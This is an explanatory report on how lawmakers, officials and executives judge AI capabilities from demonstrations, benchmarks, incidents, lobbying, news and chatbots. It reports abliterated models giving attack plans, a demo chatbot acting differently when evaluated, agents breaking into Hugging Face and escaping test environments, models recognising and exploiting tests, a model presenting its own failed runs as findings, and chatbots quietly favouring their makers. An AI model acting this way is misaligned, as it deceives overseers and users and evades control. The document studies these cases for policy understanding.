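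AI literacy, or knowing how AI systems work and where they fail, might help people judge them more than practice does. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey, perhaps because they knew that the developers in METR's earlier trial had overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR leans weakly towards that explanation, but its staff may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that simple warnings about AI's uneven performance could improve people's expectations, though they didn't test any. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee accurate expectations, since LEAP's experts badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

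### From the public to officials and executives

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, recruited in the United States through websites that pay for short tasks. None of the experiments studied legislators, military commanders or chief executives as a group. Apart from METR's developers, the closest evidence on skilled professionals comes from a 2023 experiment that Dreyfuss and Raux cite. Management consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse when they failed to recognise that a task was beyond its abilities, so skill in one's own job evidently doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

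Human projection probably extends to officials and executives, because it comes from knowing a lot about people and little about the model, as most of them do. Higher stakes may not help much. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research in which even very large rewards hardly reduced errors in how people revise their beliefs. The size of the effect is much less certain, because participants in an experiment see only a few answers, while a minister also has advisers, test results and staged demonstrations.

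The tasks senior people try also differ from those in the experiments. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to draft letters and summarise documents never sees it attempt a week of programming or a mathematical proof. If the letters are mediocre, human projection would lead that person to assume that the model can't do harder work, and so to underestimate models most in the fields where they are strongest. It could also lead someone who gets excellent letters to trust the model with a budget calculation that nobody has checked.

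## How demonstrations, test scores and incidents change minds

Officials who use AI only to draft letters may still learn what else it can do from demonstrations that researchers stage for lawmakers, scores that testing groups publish, and occasional news reports of a model doing something alarming. All three have caught officials' attention. But hardly anyone has measured officials' beliefs before and after, so it is largely unknown whether this exposure has made those beliefs more accurate.

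### Demonstrations for lawmakers

In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a closed-door briefing where they could question AI models that had no safeguards. Nickel (2026) reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that presenters from NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism research centre, contrasted "censored" models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which refuse dangerous requests, with "abliterated" ones, whose refusal mechanism has been disabled. The centre's researchers had asked one model of each kind to plan an attack on a public celebration. The censored model refused and the other gave instructions.

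The House members were alarmed. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans said the models had answered questions about making a nuclear bomb.

The members could soundly conclude that people can remove a model's safeguards, and that it may then answer requests it would otherwise refuse. But they could not tell whether the answers would work, because few members of Congress can distinguish a correct account of bomb-making from a plausible but wrong one, and the speed of a reply doesn't indicate whether it is correct. This kind of demonstration also doesn't show how much the answers add to what an attacker could find with a search engine.

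The presenters also concealed the models' names, so members could not tell how advanced the models were. Outsiders can disable refusals this way only if they have the model's weights, the numbers that define it. In cybersecurity, the best models with public weights perform about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Users have also found ways around the safeguards on mainstream chatbots, so a viewer who assumed from the censored model's refusal that those chatbots are safe would be making the opposite mistake.

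Lawmakers can judge some demonstrations much better than others. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes CivAI, a nonprofit whose two founders show state lawmakers and officials how criminals could use AI against them personally. For a 2025 session in Sacramento, they used public tools and information from the web to make fake emails, images, recordings and news stories. California Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal let them imitate him and called the copies of his voice and face "strikingly accurate".

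Lowenthal knows how he looks and sounds, so he could judge the quality of the imitation of him well. He would need other evidence to know how often criminals make such fakes or how many voters would believe them. CivAI's founders do not recommend particular policies, and one said he hoped lawmakers would act on the current state of the technology rather than an outdated impression of it.

Other organisers want a particular result. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought research teams from 14 universities to a House office building. Congressional staff and Representative Bill Foster tried tools that designed viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments. The group's director says in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025) that he is confident the exhibition will help motivate Congress to pass legislation. An organiser with that aim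 has little reason to include a tool that failed to do anything dangerous.

Presenters also choose examples for practical reasons. One team at the exhibition showed a hospital chatbot that followed a cost-cutting instruction only when it was being evaluated. The model's answers varied, so the team refined the prompt until the behaviour appeared consistently. They chose this fairly mild example over more dramatic ones because it was more reliable. The staff who watched the demonstration saw real model behaviour, but could not tell how often it would occur without that preparation.

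A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a model does something with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, a presenter who makes $n$ attempts beforehand will find at least one example with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A presenter who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one example of something the model does only 1% of the time, and is practically certain to find one if the model does it half the time. The audience will probably see the same demonstration in both cases, so they learn almost nothing about how often the model does what they were shown.

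An unrehearsed question gives better evidence of how readily a model complies than a prepared example does. A model that complies half the time is 50 times as likely to comply with a viewer's question at the first attempt as one that complies 1% of the time. Garbarino therefore learned more by asking his own question, although the presenters had still chosen the model.

Controlled tests can add information that a live session lacks. In an Epoch AI test, a model with public weights hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*. An official can use that price to consider who could afford such an attack.

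### How people misread METR's time-horizon chart

METR's chart of the time horizons of frontier models released since 2019 has indirectly reached at least one senior politician. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, the chart contributed to *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project that the US vice president has read.

METR (2026) published corrections by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, who often sees people misinterpret it. The table combines these corrections with the explanations accompanying METR's chart, using a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours as the example.

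| Common reading | What the figure means |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for eight hours | It has about an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and is usually several times faster when it succeeds |
| It can do anything a person can do in a working day | The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity; horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter |
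| It can do a day of an experienced employee's work | The comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer |
| A manager can safely hand over any task shorter than eight hours | Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more |
| Doubling the horizon would double the amount of work automated | The remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix |
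| A new model missing from the chart must be weaker | METR does not have the capacity to test every model |

Readers also take the figures to be more precise than they are. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When intervals are this wide, an official can infer almost nothing about which of two models is better from a 20% difference in their estimated horizons.

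The interval is wide partly because there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models made their progress in 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR's author replies that the trend is more trustworthy than any single point on it. The tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, so errors in a few of them hardly change the slope. This is a good defence of the long-run trend but a weaker one of claims that progress sped up in 2025. METR had not timed people on most of the longer tasks, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could look like a change of pace.

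In January 2026 the author still believed that time horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run, and that if the trend continued they would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. METR's November results suggest that this forecast was too slow. Going from a 40-hour week to 167 hours takes about 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is between seven and eight months, which would put the month-long horizon in mid-2027. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that even an official who avoided every mistake in the table could have expected too little progress.

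A month-long time horizon would not mean that AI could do most jobs. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that many people read the original paper as predicting that AI could do so within five years, although the paper measured only technical and reasoning tasks. *AI 2027* adds further assumptions. METR's author warns that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to how fast the growth of time horizons accelerates, and there is little data on this. Changing that assumption can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

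The evidence for these misreadings comes from the experience of people who discuss the chart, mostly with others who follow AI. No published study seems to have tested how legislators or executives interpret it.

### Record scores and failed tasks

On November 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its combined benchmark index. Six days later, it published a test in which none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. An executive who saw only one of these results might plan to replace researchers after the first or cancel the firm's AI subscriptions after the second.

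The model at the top of the index did better than others on the benchmarks, most of which have answers that are easy to grade. It may still need help to do a particular job, and models with similar scores may not be equally useful. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index.

Small differences on the index mean even less. Lee gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* put it at 166, presumably because Epoch had updated its calculations. Some of the underlying tests may also be poor. Epoch recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

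The work test is also easy to misread. In the October round, Hong and colleagues graded each model against a list of requirements that Epoch expects an employee to meet. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of those requirements, not that the model was two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The requirements it met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

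One of the mistakes would have been hard for a layperson to notice. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An official who received that report would probably have believed it. Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design was much easier to see. It crammed too much information into a chart that an Epoch designer had kept simple.

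"No model met the standard on any task" also makes AI sound less useful than Epoch finds it. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, models will keep failing the test however good they become. Anyone tracking progress should therefore count the removed tasks as well as the failures on the remaining ones.

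The test also covers only one small research organisation, and the October round had just 11 tasks. The results are a good reason to doubt that a model with a record benchmark score is ready to replace a researcher. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could replace an insurance clerk, whose work Epoch did not test. A firm could learn more by giving the model a few dozen of its own past cases and having the people who normally check the clerk's work grade the results.

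### The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it broadly. According to RTÉ, the company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and said it was discussing these abilities with US officials.

On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal reported in *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).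 He added that the bankers were already in town for other meetings, which makes this one seem a little less dramatic than the headlines suggested.

The meeting shows that Bessent and Powell, two of the most senior economic officials in the country, took Anthropic's warning seriously, but not how likely they thought an attack was. Holding such a meeting takes so little effort that it would have made sense even if they had put the chance at 1%.

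Nine days later, members of a House Oversight subcommittee discussed AI with executives and academics. Many worried openly about Mythos, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on Representative Dave Min's website. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did not trust Congress to set sensible limits in time. Others were more concerned about deepfake pornography, energy use, or federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. One Republican compared a company's automated factories to *Star Trek*.

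These remarks show what members were thinking about, but not whether Mythos had changed anyone's beliefs. Frost may have distrusted Congress on AI for years. Crane was only asking a question, and one of the experts answered that he did not think AI would kill us.

The Trump administration had largely left AI companies alone, but in June it set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) calls this an about-face triggered by concern about Mythos. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two newer models because of a reported way around their safeguards. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation complained that this ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

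The most likely explanation is that some officials had come to believe AI could be dangerous for cybersecurity. But they may have believed this already and acted only when a company said it publicly, or they may have worried about being blamed for an attack. Even if they did change their minds about hacking, we could infer little about when they expect AGI.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

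On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed another, and *Wired* reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also escaped its test environment.

An incident like this is stronger evidence of capability than a demonstration, because it involved real systems and no presenter chose it to impress an audience. It should have changed the mind of anyone who thought AI agents could not hack into a real company without human help. Most of the cybersecurity specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology already thought agents could do such things, so they had less to learn from it.

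The incidents are weaker evidence about how often models behave this way. Half a dozen breaches would be alarming in a thousand test runs, but much less so in a million. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also want to know exactly what instructions the models received, since a badly worded test can make a model look more reckless than it is. They ask whether the incidents came so close together by coincidence or because models had crossed a common threshold of ability. A third possibility is that one company's disclosure led others to check their own records.

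Officials reacted quickly. By August 3, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, had joined Democrat Delia Ramirez in asking OpenAI for a briefing, and Republican state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Neither step required a firm belief about what the model could do, because officials request briefings to learn what happened and have records preserved in case they need them later.

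Ogles had also attended the April demonstration, where he called it "extraordinary" that most of the tools were easy to get. The word suggests he learned something about how available they were, which is about the closest thing in the public record to a member of Congress changing his mind. Because he had been worried since at least April, we can't tell from the request for a briefing how much the July incident added to his concern.

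*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that by September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible limits on AI. A week later, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Whether the incidents appear to have alarmed the administration therefore depends on whether one judges by its meetings or by the president's words. Trump may have thought the models less capable than his officials did, or he may have agreed with them about the models but worried more about falling behind China.

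### The missing measurements

Surveying the same decision makers about AI capabilities before and after any of these events could separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey began three weeks after the bank meeting and closed before OpenAI's disclosure, so it lacks answers from before Mythos or after the July incidents. Asking the same 111 people again would at least show whether the later incidents changed their forecasts, although other news since July would also affect their answers.

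The closest comparison is a survey of local US officials by Hatz and colleagues. Support for regulation rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, but the specific effects officials expected from AI did not change significantly. This is a good reason not to treat the new federal policies of 2026 as proof of new beliefs about what AI can do.

Demonstrations would be the easiest events to study, because the organisers know the date and the guest list in advance. They could ask a random half of the guests to fill in a short questionnaire before the session and the other half to do so afterwards. The questions would need checkable answers, such as how often a particular model refuses a dangerous request or how many of its answers experts judge to be correct. If guests who answered afterwards were more worried but no more accurate, the session would have raised concern without improving understanding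 of AI. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any improvement had lasted.

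## Companies, advisers, news media and chatbots as sources of information

Most decision makers learn about AI from newspapers, lobbyists, colleagues, their own staff and, increasingly, chatbots. They never see a researcher demonstrate a frontier model, and few read test reports. Much of their information starts with the company that built the model, and each retelling can leave out details that show how significant a claim is. Independent advice exists, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it makes officials' beliefs more accurate.

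### How a claim changes on its way to a decision

Suppose a company gives a new model ten attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks, and the model solves 30 of the tasks. The table shows how this hypothetical result reaches a minister.

| Who passes it on | Wording | What gets lost | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The model solves 60% of expert hacking tasks | The ten attempts, and any tests with worse results | The company, which wants customers and investors |
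| Newspaper | AI can now hack like an expert | The 40% of tasks it failed | The newspaper, which wants readers |
| Lobbyist or adviser | AI can hack like an expert, so the government must act | Evidence against the policy the client wants | The client |
| Staff memo | AI can carry out expert cyberattacks | Where the claim came from | The aide, who saves time |
| Minister | AI can break into our systems | Any remaining doubt | Whoever already wanted the minister to act |

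The minister ends up believing much more than the test showed, even though nobody in this chain lies. One serious omission is that the model had ten attempts at each task. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solved 60% of tasks within ten attempts would succeed on a single attempt only about 9% of the time. A security official can reasonably use the 60% figure, because an attacker can keep trying, but an executive who wants a model to do a job correctly the first time needs the 9% figure.

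The minister may also see the claim in a newspaper, a lobbyist's briefing and a chatbot's answer, and think that three independent sources agree. If all three are based on the company's statement, the repetition is not further evidence for the claim.

Something similar but milder happened to the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). In answer to an open question, some respondents wrote that the US government has no independent way to test AI systems, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no percentage for this view. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, then reported as a key finding that the government "lacks the ability to verify" AI companies' claims. That may well be largely true, but the survey shows only that some respondents think so.

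### What the news reports

Older studies found that AI coverage relied heavily on companies as sources. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of the British articles in a 2018 study relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior executives. Six times as many articles relied on industry sources as on government sources, and nearly twice as many as on academics. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that researchers found a similar pattern in Canada.

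Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined *New York Times* articles from the first three months of 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. When an article discussed what a technology could do, its "experts" were typically industry insiders, while academics and campaigners tended to appear as sceptics. These counts don't measure whether the journalist believed the people quoted, since an article can quote an executive to criticise the company.

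Press coverage of AI includes warnings as well as hype. In a larger study, *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were 15 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to carry a cautionary moral, such as one about risk, greed or bias.

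Most of that difference reflected the generally negative tone of North American news. After adjusting for how negative each article was, Piper and Pearman found a gap of only 5 points. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of a sample of articles on other subjects.

News coverage can be cautionary and still reflect company influence. A story warning that a new model will wipe out office jobs is negative about AI's effects, but it may repeat without question the company's account of what the model can do. None of these studies checked whether the articles described AI's capabilities correctly, so they can't show whether the press leads readers to overestimate or underestimate AI. All of the studies also predate the models of 2026.

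Which newspaper a decision maker reads probably matters too. In the British study, right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a similar political divide in other coverage. It also cites a study of Chinese state-aligned media, which found that coverage expressed national pride and optimism but almost never mentioned risk. Two legislators who read different newspapers could therefore know about quite different uses of AI.

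### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbying is usually a way to help allied legislators do more, rather than to buy votes or change minds as people often assume. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which had puzzled political scientists for decades because it would be a strange way to persuade anyone.

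Legislators care about many issues and have too little time and staff to pursue them all. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues and can offer policy analysis, news of how colleagues are likely to vote, and labour such as drafting speeches and amendments. In Hall and Deardorff's model, this help lets the office do more without changing what the legislator wants.

For example, suppose two congressional offices each have 100 hours of staff time a week. One spends 10 hours on AI and the other 60. A lobbyist saves each office 20 hours of work, and each office divides the saved time in the same proportions as the rest. The first office puts 2 of those hours into AI, and the second puts in 12. The lobbyist therefore gets six times as much work on AI for the same effort by helping the second office, which is the stronger ally.

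Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, because a lobbyist's idea for an amendment is useless until the office works on it. If the lobbyist adds an hour of help for every hour the staff spend on AI, 10 hours of staff time produce 20 hours of work. An hour of staff time then achieves more on AI than on any other issue, so the office may move staff to AI from other issues.

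The theory suggests that lobbying can affect what legislators know about AI even if it doesn't change their goals. A member who hopes AI will cure diseases gets more material on medical research, and a member who fears biological weapons gets more on those. Both learn something, but their beliefs about AI may move further apart. The theory also explains why small advocacy groups with no money for campaigns can get meetings in Congress, since their research is useful to members who share their aims.

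The theory fits AI policy less well when legislators have no settled aims. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that congressional staff often come to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to spend little time on undecided members, but an outside group that does help such an office could supply both its goal and the beliefs about AI that justify that goal.

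Hall and Deardorff also argue that lobbyists rarely lie, because a lie can ruin their standing in Congress. That threat deters lying less when nobody in a congressional office can detect the lie. A false claim about how many people a factory employs is easy to expose, but one about what next year's model will do may take a year to disprove and can then pass for an honest mistake.

Companies have far more to spend on this kind of help than most other groups. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the United States and Google spent $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. The figures for Meta and Google cover many subjects besides AI, so they don't show who spends most on AI policy.

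### The shortage of expertise in government

Congress has lost many of the people who could have checked what lobbyists tell it. Noveck, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, told a House subcommittee that committee staff are about 40% smaller than in 1980. In-house expertise at the three agencies that do research, audits and budget analysis for Congress has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. These figures cover all subjects. Technical expertise has recently grown at the audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100.

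Until the 1990s Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years. The reports were approved by a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties. Congress abolished the office during a Republican drive for smaller government.

According to Transformer, company-sponsored briefings now fill much of the gap. The companies can also outbid Congress for the people who understand AI best. Hammond's example is the chipmaker Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but has an obvious financial interest in the rules on chip sales.

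National security practitioners describe the same dependence. Respondents to the IST survey complained that senior officials lack technical knowledge and that policymakers struggle to tell marketing from what AI can do. Some worried that companies could exploit this to shape policy for profit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that without its own benchmarks, the national security community has to take capability claims "on faith". Some respondents answered before the administration set up its voluntary review of powerful models in June 2026, and might be a little less pessimistic now.

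The idea that legislators know too little about AI can benefit the industry. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, calls it "a convenient narrative" because it moves responsibility from elected officials to the companies. West has a point, since legislators don't need to understand neural networks to decide who should pay when an AI system causes harm. But they need some idea of what the models can do to judge which harms are likely.

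### Who gains from exaggeration

An AI company has reasons to make its models sound more capable to investors and customers, and less dangerous to regulators. One IST respondent complained that companies keep saying everything is possible although their models fail badly in national security work. A company can also benefit from talking about danger, because it makes a product sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Readers therefore can't tell from a company's incentives alone whether a particular statement overstates or understates a model's capabilities or dangers.

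A company's statement should change an official's mind less if the company would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some useful ability. If the company would advertise the ability 95% of the time when it was real and 80% of the time when it wasn't, the advertisement should raise the official's estimate only to 54%. Admissions that hurt the company are far more informative. If the company would report a dangerous flaw 40% of the time when the flaw was real and 5% of the time when it wasn't, its report should raise the official's estimate that the flaw exists from 50% to 89%.

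Advocacy groups and sceptics select evidence too. The Center for AI Policy staged its exhibition in Congress hoping for new legislation. A sceptic can still quote METR's 19% slowdown without mentioning that it concerned the tools of early 2025. If Hall and Deardorff are right, each side mostly briefs its own allies, so competition between these groups may correct this selectivity less than one would hope.

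The best defense of the companies is that they know the most about their models and have sometimes given accurate early warnings. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The warning advertised the model, but Anthropic also gave up sales by not releasing it broadly. The warning was probably accurate, since by November even a model with public weights could hack several versions of Firefox, and such models lag behind the best closed ones.

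Companies have also volunteered unflattering information about their own models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Adding the safeguards was a precaution and did not prove that the models could give such help.

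Employees are another source. In August 2026 more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies warned in an open letter that capabilities might soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace the automation of AI development. Many of them presumably own shares in their companies, and a call for restraint seems unlikely to raise the price of those shares. An official who ignored everything from the industry would miss warnings like these.

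### Chatbots as advisers

Officials now also get advice from AI models. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, this puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day. The most common uses are background research on policies and issues (42%) and writing or editing statements, memos and reports (40%).

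The question covered any topic, so the 27% did not necessarily form their views of AI by asking AI. But the figure may understate AI's influence, because a senator who reads a memo that an aide researched with a chatbot could honestly answer that AI plays no part in his or her views.

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% vs. 57%) and to say it helps shape their perspective (30% vs. 23%). Thirteen percent of Democrats don't use it in their daily work, compared with 5% of Republicans. People who use AI more tend to view it more favourably, so this difference could eventually affect how the two parties regulate it.

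Chatbots are a poor source of information about their own capabilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan (2025) had models predict whether they would succeed at various tasks, and all of them were overconfident. Most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among the Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

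More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) compares models' self-reports with their behavior, for example by asking them whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. Current models have some skill at this but are far from perfect, and even frontier models fail on some simple cases. Training made their reports more accurate. An official can learn more by giving the model a real task and having someone qualified check the result.

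A chatbot's training data end before its release, so unless it searches the web, it may describe AI models from a year or more ago as if they were current. Searching helps, but *Revealed* (2026), an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that four leading AI tools drew on a narrow and inconsistent range of news sources. A chatbot that summarises a few news stories about a model may simply repeat the company's announcement.

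Models can also favour the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The effect for xAI was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned the other companies.

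In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in forecasts. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. Claude models also favoured Anthropic when asked whether large language models would lead to AGI, and mostly did not disclose the bias.

OpenAI's models showed no bias on these questions, although Finke and Casper had found a bias in how the company's models discussed news stories. A Google model was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found were small, and that they developed most of their tests on Claude, which may make Claude look worse by comparison.

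Chatbots may also have a broader bias in favour of AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models estimated salaries about 10% higher when a job's title was related to AI and nothing else about the job differed. This finding concerns AI's economic value rather than its capabilities, but an official who asks a chatbot whether to invest in AI may get a more favourable answer than the facts justify.

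If hundreds of congressional offices use the same chatbot, they all get the same bias. Human advisers are biased too, but their biases differ and partly cancel out.

### Independent advice

Several institutions offer advice that doesn't come directly from companies or campaigners. No study seems to have compared the beliefs of officials who used these institutions with those of similar officials who didn't, so the case for them rests mainly on their design.

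**Legislatures' own experts** answer to the people they advise. Germany kept its equivalent of the US Office of Technology Assessment, and the German office published a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Such an office can therefore work quickly, though this isn't evidence that members of parliament read the study or learned from it. The US office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money, and one advocate of reviving it thinks a modern version would need closer to $100 million. That would be only about twice what Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025.

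**Fellowships** are cheaper. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places technology experts in Congress and federal agencies. A fellow with the right training would know to ask how many attempts a model had at each task. Critics say such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sees them as broadly positive but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself.

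**Government testing institutes** can check a company's claims directly. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete for talent. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so an institute could miss a dangerous ability. A minister should give more weight to a test that found such an ability than to one that didn't.

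**Evaluators inside companies** can see evidence that outsiders can't, as METR did in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's. That is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable assessment.

**The *International AI Safety Report*** gathers evidence for governments and recommends no policies. More than 100 experts contributed, including a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers had full control of the text. This process makes the report hard to dismiss as one-sided, but it also takes time. In February 2026 the report stated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later,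 METR measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours for the Mythos preview. If "reliably" means about 80% of the time, an official who still relied on the February figure in May would have underestimated the length of tasks the best model could complete by a factor of about six.

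## How decision makers weigh studies and conflicting experts

In experiments on schooling and taxes, officials changed their beliefs in response to research but paid too little attention to how precise it was. The comparable experiments on AI tested members of the public and AI specialists, not officials, and hardly changed participants' views.

### Policymakers' first guesses and second thoughts

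*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were split almost evenly between researchers and aid agency staff. Ministers often have no time to read studies and depend on briefings from people like these.

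Participants considered hypothetical programmes to raise school enrolment from 90% through cash payments to families or free school meals. They assigned probabilities to the possible effects, which showed both what they expected and how sure they were. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they reported knowing less about such programmes. Aid agency staff fell in between.

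The policymakers' optimism was not obviously wrong, since their guesses were spread much like the results of real studies of cash payments. Among study estimates between 0 and 10 percentage points, the average gain was 4.4 points. But individual policymakers may have been too sure of their own guesses.

Participants then saw the results of two more hypothetical studies and stated their beliefs again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether one result was well above or well below the participant's own guess, and whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. They measured the weight each person gave the new results on a scale from 0 (ignoring them) to 1 (adopting them completely).

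Participants gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. When Vivalt and Coville kept only the answers with weights between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Only 55% of the answers were in that range, which means many participants were using some other rule or had trouble with the task.

The experiment also tested for variance neglect, which means giving an uncertain estimate nearly the same weight as a precise one. Participants seemed to do this, but the effect was significant in only one of three tests. The results were clearer in a follow-up, where 877 online workers bid tokens for study results of varying precision. An ideal bidder with the same beliefs would have offered about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise, but the workers offered 22 and 17. Their bids were a little closer to the ideal, at 26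 and 15, when the researchers stated sample sizes instead of intervals.

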